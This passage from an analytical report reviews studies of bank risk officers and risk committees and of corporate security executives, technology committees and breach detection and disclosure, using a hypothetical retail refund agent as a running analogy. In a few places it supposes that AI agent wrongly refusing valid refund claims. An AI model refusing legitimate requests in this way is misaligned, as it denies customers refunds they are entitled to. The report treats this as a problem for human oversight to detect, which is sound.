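Finally, the banks that had to add a risk officer or committee may have been those with the least to gain. Before the law, the four banks without an officer had less volatile shares than the 19 with one, although the difference was not statistically significant. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary of the study, suggests that banks which benefit from an officer or committee may already have had them by 2010. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two other explanations. Some banks may have taken more risk once they monitored it closely while others took less, so the changes cancelled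 out. Or banks may have filled the posts without giving anyone power, though the researchers wonder how likely that is when supervisors watch banks so closely.

### Measuring an officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure how much influence risk managers had. They built an index from six features of each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or someone equivalent
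- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The first four features concern the chief risk officer, and three of those concern the officer's standing. Ellul and Yerramilli combined all six features into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to features that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves how much each feature matters. The drawback is that a high score can come from a powerful officer, an active committee or both.

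They calculated the index for 72 of the largest listed US banks from 1994 to 2009. These banks held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Only 40% had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all did by 2008, partly because the definition was broad. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that it could include a chief lending officer or chief compliance officer with company-wide responsibilities. By the time of the crisis, having a chief risk officer hardly distinguished one bank from another, but the officers' standing still varied a great deal. Over the whole period, the officer was an executive in 40% of bank-years and among the five highest-paid in 21%.

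Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans, and better returns for shareholders. It was also associated with a return on assets 89% higher than average, and it is hard to believe that a stronger risk department caused a difference that large. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these effects because the crisis comparison cannot account for every difference between banks.

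They then looked at the whole period from 1995 to 2010. The same difference in the index was associated with 5% lower tail risk when they compared banks with one another, and 13% lower when they followed each bank over time. Those differences amount to losses on the worst trading days that were smaller by about 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively. The Dodd-Frank estimates for committees were too imprecise to rule out a benefit of 0.25 points. Although a higher score is not the same as a new committee, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

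Selection is a problem here too, because cautious banks may treat their risk managers better. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that had the largest losses on their worst days during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster than other banks. To address this, the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. They reasoned that a bank's peers can influence how it organizes risk management but have no direct effect on its later losses. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. But banks of similar size often do similar business, so their scores may partly reflect shared conditions.

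The evidence for powerful officers also weakens when Ellul and Yerramilli replace the index with two separate measures, the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, better board oversight accounted for most of the reduction in tail risk and bad loans, while higher relative pay for the officer was mainly associated with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither measure was significantly related to tail risk once they followed each bank over time.

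The pay measure was also very rough. Companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and in about four-fifths of bank-years the risk officer was outside that group or didn't exist. In those cases, the researchers substituted a figure, usually just below the fifth-highest earner's pay. They argue that this makes an effect harder to find. It also makes it impossible to tell from the index whether an officer just missed the top five or was far down the hierarchy.

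Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether it mattered whom the chief risk officer reported to. According to a summary by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board gave shareholders higher returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Higher returns during a crash suggest that a bank avoided some of the worst losses, but do not directly measure safety.

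How the board uses its information may matter too. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks, found a strong association between boards' "risk appetite" practices and both performance and tail risk. A bank's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept. For the refund agent, it might be a limit on how many valid claims the agent may refuse before someone has to switch it off.

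### How an appointment can backfire

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that chief risk officers encouraged the kind of risk-taking that banks had appointed them to control. Regulators brought in new rules in the early 2000s after a series of scandals, and many banks promoted their risk experts to show they took the rules seriously. Over the following years, those banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply.

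Researchers examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010, according to the University of Toronto. Banks with a chief risk officer were "substantially more likely" to use the riskiest kinds: credit derivatives, swaps and options traded privately instead of on an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and generally safer. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. The whole credit derivatives market was booming then, so one bank's growth proves little. The contrast between risky and safer derivatives is better evidence, because a bank that was simply getting bigger would probably have bought more of both.

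Pernell and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is the agenda that risk officers brought with them. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people were worried about a crash, so they began to present themselves as able to increase profits. They now aimed to maximize risk-adjusted return, which is profit relative to the risk taken. According to the American Sociological Association, they came to see a bank's safety margins as a waste of shareholders' money, and derivatives as a way of taking risk up to the permitted limit. For example, if a bank could safely lose $100 million and had only $60 million at risk, an officer whose job was to prevent losses would be content, but one who wanted to maximize returns would look for a use for the other $40 million.

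The second reason is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Dobbin and colleagues call the version in banks "organizational licensing". Once a bank had put someone in charge of risk, its trading desk managers could feel that the problem was being taken care of, and they policed their own risks less. Similarly, a head of customer service who used to read fifty of the refund agent's refusals every Monday might stop when the company appoints a chief AI officer. Unless the new officer reads at least as many, the company could end up checking fewer refusals than before.

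Records of derivatives don't show why banks bought them, so both mechanisms remain interpretations. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire someone to manage the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management the following year. In the Dodd-Frank study, Balasubramanyan and colleagues estimated that having to appoint an officer raised a bank's trading derivatives by 1.4 times its assets. That estimate cannot settle the question, because the interval runs from −3.2 to +6.1 and the true effect could easily have been a large fall.

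Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives than American banks, as Pernell told the University of Toronto. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers had a different professional agenda, or whether chief executives and large investors restrained them. If the agenda made the difference, companies should worry about what they ask their chief AI officers to do. American risk officers began aiming to raise profits as their profession changed, but many companies ask their chief AI officer to speed up adoption from the first day.

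### Committees that banks chose, and committees they had to have

If a risk officer or committee does its job well, a bank may reasonably decide to take more risk, much as a driver with good brakes can safely go faster. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory in which a committee can be valuable even though nobody expects it to reduce risk, because its main job is to make sure that the board can trust the bank's measures of risk. A large bank with complicated trading operations needs this more than a local lender, whose auditors can check most of what matters. Many large, complex banks chose to have a committee before Dodd-Frank.

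In the later version of their study, Stulz and colleagues followed banks from 2003 to 2018 and added the Sharpe ratio to measure whether shareholders earned enough for the risks they bore. The ratio is the return on a bank's shares above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the shares' volatility. A committee that prevents only foolish risks should raise the ratio, even if the bank becomes no less volatile.

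The study treated large banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 as volunteers, and those that did so in 2010 or later as compelled. It found no significant change in risk or performance among the compelled banks. After the volunteers set up their committees, they had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on the worst days, but also higher volatility and lower profits and share returns. A study that measured only volatility would have concluded that voluntary committees made banks riskier.

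The clearest benefits came at banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily and put experts on it. Stulz and colleagues counted members as experts if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had a master's degree in business or finance. Among the voluntary committees, those with experts as half their members were associated with bad loans lower by 0.25% of assets than those with no experts. That is a large difference, since bad loans averaged about 0.5% of assets at banks with a committee in 2006. Banks with more experts on a voluntary committee also had higher Sharpe ratios. At banks that were required to have a committee, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses, but also with higher profits.

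Even voluntary committees don't seem to have helped much in the crisis. Of 61 large banks in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. In 2007 and 2008, banks with a committee were no less risky than those without and had a slightly lower return on assets. Stulz and colleagues also found no benefit in those years from having more experts on the committee. Ellul and Yerramilli had earlier found smaller losses at banks with better oversight, which they measured by directors' financial experience and meeting frequency. The newer analysis covered fewer than 80 bank-years, so a real effect would have been easy to miss.

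Banks that chose to set up a risk committee are hard to separate from banks that were compelled to. By 2018, 54% of smaller banks had a risk committee even though Dodd-Frank did not require one, so some of the compelled banks would probably have set one up anyway. Stricter lending may also explain the volunteers' better results, because a bank that recruits experienced directors to a new risk committee is probably tightening its lending standards at the same time.

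In 2017, one of the researchers held long interviews with the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks. The chairs said they got information directly from the chief risk officer rather than through the chief executive. None of the chairs whose committees existed because of Dodd-Frank wanted to return the work to the audit committee. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees were not rubber stamps.

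That may be too generous, because the chairs had agreed to take part and few people would describe their own committee as a rubber stamp. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they gave an average of 1.7 for how often they disagreed with management about risk policy. Management's policies may have been sound, or the chairs may rarely have challenged them. Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial institutions that formed risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, concluded that the committees' effect was largely symbolic.

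The interviews also suggest why a compulsory committee might do less good. The chairs said that regulatory matters took up an average of 54% of their meeting time, which left less than half for everything else. Members of an AI committee required by law might likewise spend most of a meeting confirming that every system has the right paperwork, and have little time left for the complaints about refunds.

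### Power or choice

Most of the studies that found benefits measured more than whether a bank had a chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli included the officer's rank and pay, and Aebi and colleagues included whom the officer reported to. The Dodd-Frank study and the work on derivatives recorded little more than whether a bank had such an officer, and found either no benefit or signs of harm. One would expect these results if appointing an officer helps only when that officer has power.

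But powerful risk officers may be more common at banks that already wanted one. A chief executive who wants to hear about risks will tend to appoint an officer early, pay them well and act on their warnings. One who appoints an officer only because a regulator insists can just give the title to an existing manager. No study so far has separated the effect of the officer's power from the effect of the bank's willingness to have one.

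The distinction matters for AI rules. A law could require companies to give the executive power, if that is what makes the difference, but a compulsory appointment will achieve little if the result depends on a company's willingness, however carefully lawmakers define the job. The Federal Reserve's rule told banks whom the officer must report to, so it could have tested which matters. It didn't provide that test because it affected only four banks and there are no data on their reporting lines before and after.

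A company can protect some of its risk officer's independence in writing. James Lam, a former chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had lacked a strong, independent chief risk officer. At E*Trade, Lam had sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the chief risk officer, or change their pay, without the risk committee's approval. A retailer could adopt the same rule for whoever is accountable for its refund agent. This would make it harder to punish that person for reporting bad news, but the company would still have to decide whether they can switch the agent off.

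## Do companies with a senior security executive suffer fewer breaches?

Nobody seems to have published a convincing comparison of breach rates at companies with and without a chief information security officer. Most researchers have studied either chief information officers, who run a company's computer systems but may not be in charge of security, or all IT executives as a group. Companies with an IT executive in senior management often report fewer breaches, but the result changes with the sample and method.

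Studies that single out the security chief have mostly measured outcomes other than breaches. Gao, Wattal and Thatcher studied innovation in *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, and Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues studied share prices in *The Impact of CISO Appointment Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, came closer to measuring safety. Prince (2010) reports in *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* that, in the five countries the institute studied, breaches cost an average of 21% less per compromised record when a chief information security officer led the response.

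That figure covers only companies that had already suffered a breach, so it can't show whether their security chiefs had prevented other breaches. Cost per record also tends to fall as breaches get bigger. If an investigation costs £1 million and each lost record adds £50, a breach of 10,000 records costs £150 per record and a breach of 100,000 costs £60. Companies with a security chief could have a lower cost per record only because they are larger and lose more records at a time.

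### Technology executives at the top

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021), which studied breaches from 2005 to 2017. Companies reported fewer breaches of every type examined if their chief information officer belonged to the top management team, the small group of most senior executives. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had IT expertise also tended to report fewer. The results held when the researchers matched companies with similar ones.

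Haislip and colleagues nevertheless argue that no single executive can carry the risk, and that the chief executive, finance chief and chief information officer share it. This makes sense, because a chief information officer can ask to replace an old payment system, but the finance chief has to find the money and the chief executive has to put up with the disruption.

Four years earlier, the same researchers reached rather different results in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017). The paper used 9,633 firm-years of data on large and mid-sized US companies from 2005 to 2013, and 127 of those firm-years included a reported breach. The table shows the estimates with all four features in the same model. The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from the published p-values. Breaches are rare enough that a change in the odds is almost the same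 as a change in the probability.

| Feature of the company | Odds of a reported breach | 95% interval | Breaches at companies with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief information officer | −3% | −47% to +76% | 19 |
| Chief executive with IT expertise | +78% | 0% to +214% | 12 |
| Finance chief with IT expertise | −56% | −81% to +4% | 4 |
| Technology committee of the board | +194% | +34% to +546% | 5 |

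The estimated effect of a chief information officer on breaches is close to zero, but the interval is wide enough to include a large reduction, so the two papers' findings on this role may be compatible. The papers disagree about chief executives with IT expertise, who were associated with more reported breaches in the earlier paper and fewer in the later one.

In 2017, Haislip and colleagues interpreted the rise in reported breaches under expert chief executives and technology committees as a sign of better detection, and the fall under expert finance chiefs as a sign of better prevention. Both interpretations are possible, but if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, we can't tell from the number of reported breaches which executives are helping.

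They also noted that companies with both a technology committee and an expert chief executive or finance chief had no reported breaches. This is weak evidence for sharing the risk, because it covers only about 40 firm-years, in which one would expect half a breach at the average rate.

An older study, *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (Kwon, 2010), found that companies with an IT executive among their top-paid executives in a given year had about 31% lower odds of a breach the next year, with a 95% interval from 55% lower to 5% higher. Kwon counted chief information officers, chief security officers and chief information security officers as IT executives, using a pay database that listed five to nine top executives per company. Of the 1,462 companies in the sample, 283 had one. Kwon searched news reports from 2003 to 2008 for breaches and found 232 at large and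 mid-sized listed US companies.

The odds that external auditors would report weaknesses in these companies' IT controls were also about 52% lower, with an interval from 10% to 74% lower. This result is probably more reliable than the one for breaches, because it doesn't depend on a breach being discovered and reported in the news. *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, a version of the study that Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang published later, again linked IT executives in top management to fewer breaches.

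The main weakness of the 2010 estimates is that Kwon adjusted for profitability and the industry's use of IT, but not for company size. In the 2017 data from Haislip and colleagues, the typical company with a breach had more than six times the assets of the typical company without one. If the largest companies have so many highly paid executives that the head of IT is rarely listed, size alone could make companies with a listed IT executive look safer.

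### What pay adds

An IT executive's pay is a rough guide to their standing in the company. Kwon matched each breached company with three similar companies that had not been breached, and found fewer breaches where IT executives earned more. Salary seemed to matter more than bonuses and shares. Kwon had expected this because breaches depend partly on luck. An executive who takes every sensible precaution may still lose a bonus when an attacker finds an unknown flaw, whereas a salary rewards the precautions themselves.

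But in the gap in pay between IT executives and their colleagues, bonuses and shares mattered more than salary. Kwon explains this with tournament theory, in which executives work harder when they can win a larger reward than their peers. A company that wanted to apply the findings would have to give its head of IT a generous salary and larger bonuses than colleagues such as the head of sales receive.

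But the estimates for pay gaps are too large to believe. One implies that closing a 10% gap in bonuses and shares would cut the odds of a breach by more than 99%. Estimates this extreme often arise when a model has too few cases for the number of variables it includes. The direction of the estimates may still be right, but they are too unreliable to use in setting executive bonuses.

Companies whose IT executives turned over faster than their other executives also had more breaches. The departures may have left security projects unfinished, or the executives may have left because they expected breaches.

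### Executives who appear to make things worse

The cybersecurity company ISTARI summarizes research in which companies that publicly disclosed having a chief information officer were more likely to suffer a breach. This conflicts with the studies by Kwon and by Haislip and colleagues, but that may be partly because the companies that disclose one are also more attractive targets. A company that depends on customer data has more reason than a cement maker to tell investors who manages its systems, and it has more that attackers want to steal.

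Breaches were also less likely when the chief information officer had previous experience in technology, had held the post longer, or sat on another company's board. They were more likely when the officer had spent a long time at the company in other jobs. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a company required to name someone may get less protection by promoting a long-serving manager from another department than by hiring a specialist.

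Board committees show the same pattern. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found that between 2005 and 2014, companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Young committees and external attacks accounted for most of the link, which weakened as committees became established. A new committee may order a search that uncovers a breach, or the company may have created the committee because attackers were already targeting it.

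### Why the sign changes

The largest study of committees, Frank's *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 70,606 firm-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 confirmed breaches. In an ordinary regression, most kinds of specialized governance, including committees and directors with relevant expertise, were associated with more breaches. But when Frank controlled for fixed differences between companies, those with a cybersecurity committee had significantly fewer.

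This could happen, for example, if companies that are attractive targets for attackers, such as banks, are also more likely to have a committee.

| Companies | Firm-years | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting targets with a committee | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Tempting targets without one | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Other companies with a committee | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Other companies without one | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
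| All companies with a committee | 1,500 | 28 | 1.9% |
| All companies without one | 8,500 | 110 | 1.3% |

The committee reduces breaches in both groups, but companies with a committee have a higher breach rate overall because tempting targets make up a third of their firm-years, compared with about 6% for companies without one. A fixed-effects model avoids this mistake by comparing each company's years with a committee to its own years without one.

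Frank's explanation for the positive association is that companies often set up committees after a breach. Other research supports this. *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* (American Accounting Association) reports that companies that have suffered breaches are more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's charter. *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (Gao, 2023) found that breaches at other companies in the same industry made a company more likely to bring a chief information security officer into top management.

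Fixed effects don't solve this problem and can even reverse the bias. A company might have its only breach in year five, set up a committee in year six and have no more breaches through year ten. It would then have one breach in five years without a committee and none in five years with one. But at the average rate in Frank's data, a company would have only about 0.08 breaches in five years, so the second period would probably have been free of breaches anyway. If many companies set up committees after a breach, committees would appear to prevent breaches even if they did nothing.

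A better test would compare companies that set up a committee after a breach with similar breached companies that did not. Even then, a company that creates a committee may buy better security software in the same month, and researchers could mistake the software's effect for the committee's.

### Boards that changed first

Klein, Manini and Shi (2021), in *Across the Pond*, reduced the timing problem by measuring changes to boards before counting breaches. They studied more than 2,000 US companies around the 2016 adoption of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The law applies to American companies with users in the EU and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Between the year before the law's approval process began and the year after its adoption, the share of boards that discussed cyber risk in their annual shareholder filings rose from 10.7% to 23.1%. The share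 that assigned oversight of it to the board or a committee rose from 8.9% to 17.3%.

Companies whose boards changed most between 2014 and 2016 had fewer attacks and breaches from 2017 to 2019. Boards tended to change more at companies that already faced greater cyber risk. One would normally expect those companies to have more breaches later, so the result is encouraging.

The study is still weaker evidence than its design suggests. Klein and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether the law changed boards, using health care companies for comparison because they already had to follow a US privacy law. They had no comparable test of whether the boards reduced breaches. Each board chose how much to change, so selection could explain the result. Companies with more business in Europe changed no more than others, which raises some doubt about whether the law was the main cause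 of the changes. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that prominent attacks in those years probably influenced boards too.

There is some evidence that executives and directors with technology experience help more together than separately. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) examined whether chief executives of Fortune 500 companies had worked in IT, and whether directors also sat on the boards of technology companies, from 2009 to 2018. Both were associated with a lower chance of a breach at larger companies compared with smaller ones, and each had a stronger effect when the other was present.

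This supports the argument for shared responsibility better than the earlier finding based on 40 firm-years. A chief executive who wants to spend two years replacing old systems may get further with directors who have watched another company do it. But Li and colleagues measured expertise rather than responsibility, so their results don't show what would happen if a company gave a security executive the final say. Even the smaller companies were in the Fortune 500, so the findings may not apply to a retailer with one IT manager.

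### Ratings instead of breaches

Security ratings avoid the problem that breaches are rare, because every company can have a rating every year. The Diligent Institute's *Cybersecurity, audit, and the board* (2024) compared the ratings of 4,149 companies in seven countries. Bitsight rates each company from 250 to 900, based on what it can observe of the company's security from outside. The ratings can reflect outdated software on a public website, but not an employee emailing a customer list to the wrong person.

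| Board structure | Companies | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized committee for risk, cybersecurity or safety | 1,065 | 710 | 730 |
| Audit committee only | 2,888 | 710 | 720 |
| Neither | 196 | 650 | 660 |

Companies with a specialized committee had the same average rating as those with an audit committee, and the medians differed by one step on Bitsight's scale. Companies with neither did worse, but they are a small and unusual group. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that the audit committee oversaw cybersecurity wherever there was no specialized committee.

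Industry may also explain some of the difference. Financial companies made up 33% of those with top-tier ratings and 11% of those in the bottom tier. Many financial companies face strict security rules, and large banks must have a risk committee, so the comparison is partly between financial companies and others.

Diligent Institute also reports that companies with a cybersecurity expert on the relevant committee had an average rating of 700, while those whose expert sat elsewhere on the board averaged 580. It takes this as evidence that boards should put their experts on that committee, but the 580 average comes from two companies.

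The people who produced the comparison have a commercial interest in it. Frimpong, Schindlinger and Vadala, who summarized it for a Harvard Law School forum, work for Diligent Institute and Bitsight. Diligent sells software to boards and Bitsight sells security ratings. Both benefit if directors believe that board structure and ratings matter, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Whom the security chief reports to

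After a large data breach in 2013, the American retailer Target hired a new security chief who reported to the chief information officer. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because security warnings can delay systems that a chief information officer wants to launch. CSO's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) supported the critics by citing a survey of more than 9,000 respondents worldwide by PwC and two trade magazines. In that survey, organizations whose security chief reported to the chief information officer had 46% higher financial losses from security incidents, and 14% more downtime, than those whose security chief reported to the chief executive.

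These figures cannot show that the reporting line caused the difference in losses. Security chiefs may be more likely to report directly to the chief executive at small companies, which have fewer layers of management and less money to lose. If losses rise in proportion to revenue, a group of companies with 46% more revenue would have 46% higher losses regardless of the reporting line. A few very large losses could also produce the gap. If 1,000 companies each lose £1 million, the average rises by 46% when one of them loses £461 million instead.

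Respondents also estimated their own losses. A security chief with access to the chief executive might get better figures from the finance department and report higher losses, or might have a reason to understate them. CSO found the same pattern in the previous year's survey, but that survey would have had the same problems. John Pescatore, a security expert quoted in the article, saw "zero real-world correlation" between security and whether the security chief reported to the chief information officer.

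A security chief who reports outside IT could even raise the number of known incidents. Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018) found in *The influence of a good relationship* that such chiefs had better relationships with internal auditors, and that better relationships were associated with more detected incidents.

Gao's third essay has the most careful statistical analysis of whom the security chief reports to, but its outcome is company performance, not breaches. Gao used quarterly data from 2016 to 2020 on large and mid-sized US companies outside the IT industry, and measured "security awareness" by counting security-related words in what executives told investors on earnings calls. More talk of security was associated with lower operating income in the next quarter. The association was strong at companies where the security chief reported to the head of IT, and roughly zero where the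 chief reported to someone outside IT.

Gao suggests that a boss outside IT can better balance security against the needs of the business. For example, that boss might reject a login procedure that takes each employee ten minutes a day. Rejecting it could help profits while making a breach more likely, so better financial performance is a poor substitute for a count of breaches. The difference between the two reporting lines was barely statistically significant, and only about 5% of the observations had a security chief with a recorded reporting line.

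In the same essay, Gao examined chief digital officers, whose job is to promote new technology. Investors valued digital transformation more highly when these officers reported to the head of IT than when they reported elsewhere, the opposite of the pattern for security chiefs. Gao's results therefore conflict on where a chief AI officer should report if the job is both to promote AI and to control it.

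## Which arrangement finds and discloses breaches sooner?

Nobody seems to have compared how quickly companies discover breaches under a single accountable executive and under a committee. A preliminary study found that companies with a technology committee on the board discover breaches sooner, and a larger study links better-paid technology executives to earlier disclosure. Neither study gives much reason to prefer one arrangement over the other, partly because finding a breach, stopping it and telling people about it are separate tasks.

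### Finding, containing and disclosing

*Cybersecurity Issues in Securities Enforcement and Litigation*, a presentation by the law firm Pillsbury, reproduces IBM's averages for how long companies take to find and contain breaches. In the 2025 figures, companies took 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it, down from 204 and 73 in 2023. If a company appointed a security chief in 2023 and then found breaches 23 days sooner, the improvement could therefore reflect the general trend rather than the appointment.

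An executive can shorten the time to discovery mainly by paying for monitoring software, staff to read the alerts, and searches of old records, but a committee can approve the same budget. At the retailer with the refund agent, someone reading a sample of refusals every week might have caught the problem well before six weeks had passed.

Containment depends more on authority, because someone has to declare an incident and disconnect the system, even if customers then can't place orders for a day. It also depends on escalation rules, which tell staff whom to alert and how soon. If an analyst can only report to a committee that meets every quarter, the report will wait about six weeks on average. Few companies would handle a known attack that way, but a pattern of odd complaints could easily wait that long. NACD's *Cyber Oversight Under Pressure*, from a US association of company directors,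 advises boards to leave the response to management and to watch for delays or unclear ownership. A little evidence suggests that a senior executive helps at this stage. Gao cites research by Zafar and colleagues (2016) in which companies with a chief information officer in top management acted more quickly to recover from a breach.

The time from discovery to disclosure depends partly on the law. Under US rules described in EY's *What cyber disclosures are telling shareholders in 2023* (2023), listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material, roughly, if it would matter to investors. The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, so whoever makes that decision has some control over the deadline. An executive can speed up disclosure by convening the lawyers and the finance chief the same day,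 or delay it by repeatedly asking for more analysis.

Faster disclosure isn't always better. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* notes that critics of strict deadlines argue early disclosure can reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it, which may attract more attacks and give companies a reason to manipulate what they say about an incident. But Nanyang Technological University's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026) reports that rapid disclosure strengthens investors' confidence. Delay can also be expensive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Yahoo $35 million for disclosing a breach late.

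### Do technology committees find breaches faster?

Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, studied listed companies that suffered data breaches between 2010 and 2021 and found that those with a technology committee on the board identified breaches more quickly. This is the most direct evidence on detection time, but it comes from a short conference paper whose results they call preliminary. Their summary doesn't include the difference in days. They left cause and effect to later work, and no fuller version seems to have appeared.

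One alternative explanation is that companies with committees suffer different kinds of breach. *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, by Jia, Pan and Shan, analysed 19,255 incidents and found that companies took about 79 days longer to report breaches led by insiders than external ones. This is a delay in reporting, but an employee who misuses a valid password is probably also harder to notice. Suppose insiders cause 10% of breaches at companies with a committee and 30% at the rest, and that each insider breach takes 79 days longer to find. Companies with a committee would then find breaches about 16 days sooner on average, even if their committees did nothing to speed up detection.

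Missing dates are another problem. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a working paper on directors with IT degrees, notes that some breaches have no recorded start date, because companies have difficulty working out when an intrusion began, and that some have no discovery date. Researchers can calculate a detection time only when they have both dates. Companies that keep good logs can probably supply them more often, so the breaches in such studies may not be typical. Committees that order searches of old records may also look slower than they are, because the searches turn up breaches that began long ago.

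### More detection, or more breaches?

Companies with a technology committee report more breaches, which Higgs et al. and Haislip et al. both attribute to better detection. Investors may agree, since Higgs et al. found that share prices fell less after an external breach if the company had a committee. But a committee can reassure shareholders even if it has never found anything.

Haislip and colleagues estimated that having a technology committee nearly tripled the odds of a reported breach. If better detection and disclosure explain the whole increase, similar companies without a committee must have been detecting and disclosing no more than about 34% of their breaches, since a committee can't raise that share above 100%. That is possible, because nobody knows how many breaches go unnoticed. But the estimate rests on five reported breaches in 230 firm-years with a committee, only about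 two more than expected at the sample's average rate.

Haislip and colleagues acknowledge that companies with committees may simply be breached more often. They tried to correct for this with a two-stage method that first predicts which companies have a committee and then adjusts the estimate for breaches. The method works best when some of the factors that influence whether a company has a committee have no other connection with breaches. One factor they chose was how much a company's earnings vary, but this measure was more than four times as high among the breached companies in their sample as among the others. Company size may account for much of that difference, but the difference still makes the correction harder to trust.

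If committees improve detection, a company should report more breaches after it sets one up. Frank followed companies over time and found fewer breaches when they had a cybersecurity committee. This is evidence against the detection theory, but it isn't decisive. A cybersecurity committee may do different work from a technology committee, and it could prevent more breaches than it uncovers.

The extra reports from new committees don't settle the matter either, because companies may create committees when they are already under attack. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that companies tended to add directors with IT degrees in the three years after a cyberattack, which gives this explanation some support. The start dates of breaches could test it, because if new committees are instead clearing a backlog, many of the breaches they report should have begun before the committees existed.

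The working paper also found that companies with more IT-educated directors lost fewer records. It had predicted this partly because such boards should detect breaches sooner, but it didn't test detection time. It also gave companies without a breach a score of zero for records lost, so its measure of severity mixes how bad breaches were with how often they happened. IT-educated directors made up only about 0.1% of the average board.

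### Whose pay goes with earlier disclosure

Gao's second essay tests whether executives' pay was related to how soon companies told the SEC about a breach. It uses 17,020 firm-quarters of data from 2008 to 2020, covering 725 listed US companies that had suffered a breach. Gao found 94 notices to the SEC.

The essay uses a survival model, which estimates the chance that a company will file a notice at a given moment if it hasn't already. A hazard ratio above 1 means companies tend to file sooner. Gao measured pay on a logarithmic scale, so the ratios below apply when average pay is about 2.7 times as high. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

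| Whose pay is higher | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Change in the chance of filing if pay doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology executives | 1.13 | 1.01 to 1.26 | +9% |
| Other executives | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 | −9% |

On the logarithmic scale, a 1% pay rise changes the chance of filing by only about 0.1%. Gao describes the effects above as those of a 1% rise, which would make them enormous.

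Gao's explanation is that companies reward technology executives for fixing problems promptly, while other executives' pay depends more on the company's reputation and share price. The chief executive and finance chief may also be personally liable if the notice is inaccurate, so they have reason to wait until they know more. This would suggest giving the security chief a say in when to disclose.

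But Gao counted the days from the first public report of the breach in another source to the notice to the SEC, not the days from discovery to disclosure. A company that hid a breach for a year, then told the public on Monday and the SEC on Tuesday, would be recorded as taking one day. Most of the companies never filed a notice, perhaps often because the breach wasn't material. The results may therefore reflect which companies file more than how fast they file.

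The pay figures have a similar problem. Gao's data usually covered only a company's five highest-paid executives. A company with no technology executive among them counted as paying zero, so much of the apparent effect of higher pay could come from having a senior technology executive at all. That would make the result more relevant to whether companies should name one, but companies that depend heavily on technology are also more likely both to have such an executive and to suffer a breach that matters to investors.

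Gao tried to correct for selection by using differences in housing costs and wages between states to predict pay. The estimate for technology executives kept the same direction but became 29 times as large and was only marginally significant. A change that large makes the estimate a poor guide to the size of the effect. When Gao instead split executives into the chief executive and everyone else, neither group's pay was significantly related to timing.

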